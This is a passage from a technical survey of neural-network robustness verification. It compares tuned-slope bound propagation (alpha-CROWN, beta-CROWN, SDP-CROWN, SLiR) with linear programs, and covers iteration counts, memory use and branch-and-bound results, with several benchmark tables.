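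Feeding the two-input example into a second hidden layer shows the benefit. Its output f is never below 0.05. Let the new output be

g = ReLU(f + 1) − ReLU(f) − 0.9,

which is always 0.1. With CROWN's slopes, the limits on f are −0.20 and 2.05, so the neuron that receives f looks unstable. Its upper line is 0.911·f + 0.182, and the linear program gives g ≥ −0.078, which proves nothing. The program's own constraints already force f ≥ 0.05, but it keeps the upper line drawn for −0.20. Tuning the slopes behind that limit to 0.25 raises it to 0.05. The neuron is then stable, the two terms in f cancel, and the bound is 0.1.

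Linear programs can also tighten the intermediate bounds if each bound is computed with its own program, as Salman and colleagues did in their 22 CPU-year experiment. Tighter intermediate bounds always give smaller triangles, so this sequence of programs gives a result at least as tight as any tuned slopes. Tuning the intermediate bounds therefore passes a linear program with fixed intermediate bounds, but not Salman and colleagues' barrier.

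Wang and colleagues let all neurons in a layer share slopes to keep the number of slopes manageable. Xu and colleagues went further and used a single set for all intermediate and final bounds, which is only 500 slopes for five hidden layers of 100 unstable neurons each. A shared slope is a compromise, because the best value differs from bound to bound. The joint problem is also nonconcave, even when only one hidden layer's limits vary, because changing l and u changes the upper lines.

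### Measured gaps

Wang and colleagues compared tuned slopes with linear programs that used three different sets of limits. The table shows the share of 200 images verified without branching, with average times in brackets:

| Network | LP, Wong–Kolter limits | LP, CROWN limits | Tuned slopes | LP, tuned limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, adversarial | 0.5% (16 s) | 3.5% (22 s) | 14.0% (2.7 s) | 14.0% (40 s) |
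| CIFAR-10, larger, adversarial | 14.5% (612 s) | 21.5% (941 s) | 21.5% (5.5 s) | 21.5% (977 s) |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarial | 35.0% (114 s) | 36.0% (123 s) | 36.0% (2.0 s) | 36.0% (122 s) |
| CIFAR-10, small, mixed | 19.0% (84 s) | 24.0% (119 s) | 25.0% (2.3 s) | 25.0% (95 s) |

The last two columns use the same limits, so any difference between them would come from ascent that stopped short of the optimum. The shares are identical on all seven networks that Wang and colleagues tested, including these four. Local optima exist, but they did not change the count. The share of images is a coarse measure, though, and Xu and colleagues plot the bounds themselves for one problem. The tuned slopes quickly gave a tighter bound than the linear program with the initial limits, but after 200 iterations a new linear program with the tuned limits was still slightly tighter.

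Tuning the limits quadrupled the verified share on the MNIST network, where the perturbation is large. On the six CIFAR-10 networks, it added at most one percentage point over a linear program with CROWN's limits. The effect inside branch and bound was also modest. Tuning the initial limits reduced beta-CROWN's average time from 140 to 118 seconds on the Base network and from 91 to 78 seconds on the Wide network. On the Deep network, whose properties are easy to verify, it increased the average time from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds.

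### What slopes cannot remove

Tighter intermediate bounds do not always help. For r1 − r2 + 0.25, where both ReLUs receive the same x in [−1, 1], the intermediate bounds are already exact, but the best slopes still give a lower bound of only −0.25.

Chiu and colleagues distinguish this geometric loss from functional loss, which comes from a poor linear bound over the enclosing set. Over a box, the best slopes leave only geometric loss. Affine-image propagation reduces geometric loss by keeping a more accurate set. If the input region is an ellipsoid, the method describes the values entering the first hidden layer exactly. In later layers, multiplying by the weight matrix adds no error, so the only geometric loss comes from the previous layer's set.

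The method uses this set through a limit on a weighted sum of squares. Let u be a vector of length at most 1, and let the ellipsoid's points be x̂ + D·u, where D is a diagonal matrix of half-widths. The values entering the layer are then ẑ + W·D·u, where ẑ is the value at the centre. For any weights λ ≥ 0,

Σ λ_i·(z_i − ẑ_i)² = uᵀ·M·u, with M = D·Wᵀ·diag(λ)·W·D,

and this can never exceed the largest eigenvalue of M. The scaled row sums that stand in for this eigenvalue are M_ii + Σ (s_j/s_i)·|M_ij| over j ≠ i, and the largest of them is an upper limit for any positive scales s. If M has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), the plain row sums are 5 and 2, which gives a limit of 5. Scales in the ratio 3.3 to 1 change the sums to 4.303 and 4.3, and the largest eigenvalue is 4.303.

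The method's free coefficients also help, because alpha-CROWN has no slope to tune where a neuron's weight is negative. In an ablation averaged over 20 images and nine wrong classes each, freeing the coefficients tightened SDP-CROWN's bounds, using the affine image tightened them further, and tuning the scales tightened them again. On networks trained to have small norms, these variants gave nearly the same bounds.

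The next table shows verified shares for perturbations in a Euclidean ball, with average times in brackets. The first two networks have small norms and the other two do not:

| Network | Radius | Attack failed | Alpha-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 50.5% | 1.5% (1.4 s) | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 44% (2.1 s) | 49.5% (8.4 s) |
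| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (11 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 70.5% (14 s) |
| CIFAR-10, small, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% (2.3 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarial, wider margin | 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) |

Tuned slopes alone verified at most 5% of images on any of the five networks without small norms. BICCOS, which adds cuts and up to 150 seconds of branching, verified 25% and 13.5% of images on the last two networks in the table, less than the affine image achieved without branching.

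The theory also covers inputs that vary within a box. The formula then subtracts the sum of the scaled row sums, whereas the Euclidean version subtracts only the largest, so the penalty grows with the number of inputs. Chiu and colleagues report no measurements for that case. An exact description of the set does not guarantee an exact bound. For r1 − r2 + 0.25, the affine image contains only the pairs of values that can occur, those with z1 = z2, and the constant bound r1 − r2 ≥ 0 holds for all of them. The method's formula still gives −0.25, because it attaches a multiplier to the sum of squares and then minimizes over each neuron separately.

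## How many iterations to run, and what they buy

A verifier rarely runs a dual ascent to its optimum, because it can stop at any iteration with a valid bound, and inside branch and bound the time for another iteration could go to another split. The number of iterations worth running depends on how long each one takes and whether it tightens the bound more than a split would.

### What an iteration computes

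With fixed intermediate bounds, each iteration of alpha-CROWN runs one backward pass and computes its derivatives. The pass keeps one row of coefficients for each output of each subproblem, so doubling the number of outputs or subproblems doubles the work.

For a network with 100 inputs, five hidden layers of 100 neurons and nine rival classes to rule out, a pass for the nine outputs takes 5 × 9 × 100 × 100 = 450,000 multiplications. Refreshing the intermediate bounds takes more because each hidden neuron needs a lower and an upper bound, so each layer has 200 rows to pass back through all the layers before it. Over the second to fifth layers, this adds up to (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 200 × 100 × 100 = 20 million multiplications, about 44 times as many as the output pass.

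The compute needed for refreshing grows with the square of the depth, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. Depth is the main factor in one of its experiments, where Alpha-CROWN handles Mish, a smooth activation, by breaking it into a chain of elementary functions, which makes the network deeper for the verifier. On CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture, the initial bounds took 451 seconds in total with Mish and 13.6 seconds with GELU.

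An iteration on the Lagrangian decomposition dual makes one backward and one forward pass through the weights, without computing derivatives. The proximal solver makes both passes twice per iteration and also computes step sizes. De Palma and colleagues gave their solvers roughly equal time inside branch and bound, which allowed 100 proximal iterations, 160 supergradient iterations, or 260 iterations on Dvijotham and colleagues' dual.

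### Memory

For the same network, with all 500 hidden neurons unstable, a subproblem with one output needs the following variables:

| Variables | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| Slopes for the output bound | 500 |
| Decomposition multipliers | 500 |
| Multipliers in Dvijotham and colleagues' dual | 1,000 |
| Split multipliers after 20 splits | 20 |
| Separate slopes for every intermediate bound | 200,000 |

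In 32-bit arithmetic, the 500 output slopes take 8 MB for a batch of 4,096 subproblems, while the 200,000 intermediate slopes take 3.3 GB. Adam also keeps two running averages for each variable, which triples both memory requirements during the ascent.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons, whose weights take about 1.5 MB. Peak memory during branch and bound was 212 MB with 512 subproblems per batch and 1,537 MB with 4,096, nearly all of it for slopes. A large CIFAR-100 residual network had 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes.

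Their 2026 work spreads the memory over two GPUs in two ways. One is tensor parallelism, which splits both the weight matrices and the coefficient matrices. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU. But in deeper networks, their implementation falls back on interval arithmetic for intermediate bounds inside the split layers, so the bounds remain valid but loosen quickly. On the six-layer MNIST network, an output bound moved by as much as 792.

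The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the stored weights and reassembles each matrix just before the pass uses it. The bounds are bitwise identical to the single-GPU ones. For plain CROWN on wide fully connected networks, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%. In branch and bound on the MNIST network, it rose from 1,537 to 1,541 MB per GPU because each GPU still held all the slopes, so a second GPU doesn't yet make room for more subproblems per batch. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose splitting the slopes next.

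### Why later iterations gain less

The decomposition dual is concave and piecewise linear in its multipliers, so the bound rises more and more slowly along any straight line. Its slope drops wherever an input or a neuron switches to a different minimizing corner. Near the optimum, small moves cause many such switches, so successive supergradients point in conflicting directions and only small steps help.

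The standard worst-case guarantee for supergradient ascent is that the gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T iterations, so halving the gap can take four times as many iterations. This guarantee does not cover alpha-CROWN on deep networks, where the bound is not concave in the slopes.

The step size also limits what a short run can achieve. In auto_LiRPA, the default step size for slopes starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.33 after 20 iterations and 0.07 after 100. Since 0.33 is a third of the slope's range, a 20-iteration run ends while the slopes are still moving a lot. The default step size for split multipliers is 0.05.

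### When to stop

The simplest rule is to run a fixed number of iterations. De Palma and colleagues suggest plotting the bound against the number of iterations for the unsplit problem and choosing a number near where the curve flattens. Twenty is a common choice, as in the beta-CROWN and Luna experiments.

To stop once the bound is positive, a batch needs a separate test for each subproblem. One criterion that MathWorks documents for its MATLAB interface marks a subproblem as finished once the smallest bound over all its outputs exceeds a threshold. Subproblems that the ascent can't prove still run for the full number of iterations unless another rule stops them.

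MathWorks' interface to alpha-beta-CROWN uses a patience rule, which by default stops the ascent after 10 iterations without improvement. Its default batch is 64 subproblems, far fewer than the thousands used in research runs.

Keeping solved subproblems in the batch while the others continue also wastes time. Alpha-beta-CROWN can remove them during the ascent and enlarge the batch automatically, but these features complicate comparisons between versions of the tool. Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to turn both off in their two-GPU version to keep the GPUs synchronized, but at first left them on in the single-GPU version. The two versions then processed different workloads, and the two-GPU version appeared to have a 27-fold advantage, which disappeared once both ran the same code path.

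Short runs work better when each subproblem starts from its parent's optimized values. With 100 iterations per subproblem, a subproblem ten splits deep builds on about a thousand earlier iterations on closely related problems. For this reason, De Palma and colleagues lowered the initial step size from 10⁻² to 10⁻³. A one-pass bound has no optimized variables to pass on, and they give this as one reason it performs so much worse in branch and bound than on a single problem.

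### Raising the count during the search

An iteration count that suits the unsplit problem may be too low deeper in the tree, because splits also have diminishing returns. De Palma and colleagues therefore let the verifier raise the count during the search. It starts with a fast setting and can switch to slower ones from a list that give tighter bounds.

For each subproblem p, the verifier tracks how much recent splits have improved the bound, using a moving average:

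i(p) = w·(bound of p − bound of its parent) + (1 − w)·i(parent),

where w lies between 0 and 1. It also runs every setting on one test subproblem, the first it reaches four splits deep. If T is the current setting and T′ is the next, it moves to T′ when

i(p) < (test bound with T′ − test bound with T) × (time for T)/(time for T′).

Here p is the subproblem with the lowest bound in the batch. The left side estimates the gain from another split, and the right side is the gain from more iterations, scaled down by the extra time they take.

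As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 iterations take 1 second per batch and give a test bound of −0.50, while 200 iterations take 2 seconds and give −0.44. The gain of 0.06, scaled by 1/2, is 0.03. Near the root, a split might improve the bound by 0.08 on average, which is more than 0.03, so the verifier keeps 100 iterations. Deeper in the tree, suppose the parent's average is 0.05, the latest split gained only 0.01, and the weight w is 0.7. The new average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.022, which is below 0.03, so the verifier switches to 200.

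Under a simple model, the rule switches to more iterations too late. Suppose every split raises the bound by the same amount g, and the extra iterations raise every bound by Δ. The tree then needs Δ/g fewer levels, which cuts the number of subproblems by a factor of 2^(Δ/g). If the extra iterations double the time per subproblem, they reduce the total time once Δ exceeds g, but the rule doesn't switch until Δ exceeds 2g. In the invented example, the verifier should switch once a split raises the bound by less than 0.06. Real splits raise the bound by uneven amounts, so the model is only a rough guide.

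### The 2021 ablations

De Palma and colleagues built their verifier, BaDNB, from the proximal solver and several changes to an earlier branch and bound. In the table below, each row adds one change to the row above. The entries are average times in seconds on the 100 properties for each CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit and the share of timeouts in brackets:

| Version | Base | Wide | Deep | Subproblems, Wide |
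|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal solver, BaBSR splitting | 809 (20%) | 499 (10%) | 207 (3%) | 80,704 |
| Filtered smart branching | 527 (11%) | 246 (6%) | 31.5 (0%) | 21,429 |
| Intermediate bounds from CROWN, refreshed after each split | 385 (7%) | 248 (6%) | 18.0 (0%) | 15,750 |
| Intermediate bounds computed once, at the root | 329 (7%) | 230 (6%) | 11.4 (0%) | 43,953 |
| Adaptive iteration count | 309 (7%) | 166 (4%) | 10.5 (0%) | 11,259 |

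The better splitting rule brought the largest gain, especially on the Deep network. Computing the intermediate bounds only once made them looser and nearly tripled the number of subproblems on the Wide network. The verifier still finished sooner, because the average time per subproblem fell from about 16 to 5 milliseconds.

The adaptive count cut the number of subproblems on the Wide network by almost three quarters but raised the time for each to about 15 milliseconds. Total time fell by 28%. The paper reports this as a 40% reduction, but 40% is the increase in speed. On the other two networks, total time fell by only 6% and 8%.

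The paper's headline speedup of up to 50 times comes from the Deep network, where BaDNB averaged 10.5 seconds and ERAN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with linear and integer programming, averaged 546. ERAN's result came from the 2020 competition, where it ran on 14 CPU cores, while BaDNB ran on a GPU, so the speedup reflects hardware as well as method. On the Base network, BaDNB was only 2.6 times faster and timed out slightly more often (7% against 5%). Beta-CROWN overtook BaDNB later in 2021.

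### Many coarse bounds or a few tight ones

A GPU can bound so many subproblems at once that it may be better to skip the optimization. Li and colleagues argue this for control problems, where the verifier splits the input box. As a box shrinks, every relaxation inside it tightens, so coarse bounds are enough on very small boxes.

Alpha-beta-CROWN's developers chose such settings for the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. According to MathWorks's list of the settings, the verifier skips the initial attempt to prove the property without splitting, uses plain CROWN bounds, handles 1,000 subproblems at a time, and caps any optimization of slopes or split multipliers at 10 iterations.

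The number of inputs largely decides whether splitting the input into more boxes can replace optimizing the slopes. Take the one-input network h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.25 again, now on the box [−w, w]. CROWN's slope gives the bound 0.25 − w and the best slope gives 0.25 − w/2, so the optimized bound proves the property on boxes twice as wide. If the same factor held in every direction for a network with five inputs, CROWN's slope would need 2⁵ = 32 times as many boxes. A GPU can handle that, since 20 gradient steps also take dozens of times as long as a single pass. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, it would need 2³⁰⁷² times as many, which no hardware could process.

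A neuron split, the usual choice for images, directly removes the relaxation error of only one neuron. De Palma and colleagues tested three levels of tightness in the same branch and bound, with the same splitting rule. The one-pass method takes the better of CROWN's and Wong and Kolter's bounds:

| Output bound | Base: time | Base: subproblems | Deep: time | Deep: subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
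| One backward pass | 2,418 s (66%) | 725,628 | 2,055 s (53%) | 382,353 |
| 100 proximal iterations | 809 s (20%) | 166,478 | 207 s (3%) | 18,140 |
| Exact linear program | 1,352 s (25%) | 7,014 | 783 s (7%) | 848 |

The middle setting worked best on both networks. One-pass bounds were so loose that hundreds of thousands of subproblems were not enough, and the counts would be higher without the time limit. The exact bounds needed few subproblems but took about 190 milliseconds for each on the Base network, compared with 4.9 milliseconds for the proximal solver. Part of that difference comes from hardware, since the linear programs ran on six CPU cores and the proximal solver ran on a GPU.

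Running 100 iterations raised the time per subproblem only from 3.3 to 4.9 milliseconds. Much of the 3.3 milliseconds probably went to refreshing the intermediate bounds, which the verifier did after each split whichever method bounded the output. Extra iterations on the output bound add relatively little time when the rest of the work on a subproblem is already slow.

Approximate bounds also did better on a larger CIFAR-10 network with 16,643 ReLUs. Verification with exact linear programs averaged 32 subproblems and 1,314 seconds per property, and timed out on 26% of properties. BaDNB averaged 2,064 subproblems and 211 seconds, and timed out on 5%.

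Processing more subproblems isn't enough to solve hard problems. On the Base network, beta-CROWN solved only one more property on a GPU than on a single CPU core.

### Before and after optimization in 2026

The paper that introduced SLiR reports results both for its initial relaxations and after 20 gradient steps on each of the lower and upper output bounds. Each test used 100 images and four CPU cores, without branching. The table gives the number of images certified and the total time in seconds for the whole set. The attack column is the number of images on which an attack failed, an upper limit on what any method could certify:

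| Network | Attack failed | Alpha-CROWN, before | Alpha-CROWN, after | SLiR, before | SLiR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 92 | 64 (7 s) | 70 (3,488 s) | 72 (647 s) | 75 (5,794 s) |
| MNIST, Swish | 86 | 34 (10 s) | 47 (3,959 s) | 76 (567 s) | 76 (5,860 s) |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 95 | 0 (9 s) | 9 (3,625 s) | 81 (950 s) | 86 (6,940 s) |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 60 | 11 (14 s) | 14 (19,465 s) | 20 (466 s) | 21 (17,880 s) |
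| CIFAR-10, Swish | 61 | 2 (15 s) | 5 (16,339 s) | 23 (434 s) | 23 (18,372 s) |

Swish and LiSHT are smooth activations, like GELU. Over all six MNIST networks, optimization raised the number of images SLiR certified from 333 to 360 and added about 32,000 seconds of running time, or 20 minutes per additional image. Over the six CIFAR-10 networks, it raised the number from 103 to 108 and took almost six hours per additional image. A GPU would shorten these times considerably, but it would not increase the number of images certified.

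The starting relaxation mattered more than the optimization. On the five MNIST networks that both methods could handle, SLiR certified 310 images before any gradient step, in about 4,000 seconds, while alpha-CROWN certified 135 after optimization, in about 32,000 seconds. For Swish and LiSHT, alpha-CROWN builds its relaxation from those of simpler functions, so it starts with a loose relaxation that 20 steps could not tighten enough.

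The gain from the same 20 steps also depended on how the optimizer represented the slopes. Some activations have a much narrower range of useful slopes than ReLU's 0 to 1. For one neuron in the paper, the range was 0.057 to 0.125. SLiR optimizes an unrestricted variable and maps it into each neuron's useful range. On the MNIST networks, the 20 steps added 27 verified images with this mapping, but only 13 when the optimizer adjusted the slopes directly.

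Optimization helped alpha-CROWN more on sigmoid and tanh networks with six layers of 500 neurons, raising the number of certified images from 27 to 33 for sigmoid and from 10 to 20 for tanh. In both cases, 40 gradient steps increased the time from under 20 seconds to more than 3,000, about 200 times as long.

Optimization certified no additional queries in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, also from 2026. The network reconstructs images from noisy radio signals, and the property to verify is that the average pixel error stays below a threshold. The study ran 700 such queries on its largest decoder, which was trained to be easier to verify. DeepPoly, the one-pass method equivalent to CROWN, certified 211 of them at about 0.10 seconds per query. Alpha-CROWN certified the same 211 at about 0.11 seconds per query, because its first pass met the threshold each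 time and it stopped there. The other 489 remained unproved after optimization. The thresholds were 0.025 apart, so optimization may have tightened some bounds without moving them past a threshold.

A better description of the input helped far more. The verifiers certified 19 of the 350 questions that gave each received symbol its own interval, and 192 of the 350 that used the fact that a single unknown phase rotation affects all the symbols together.
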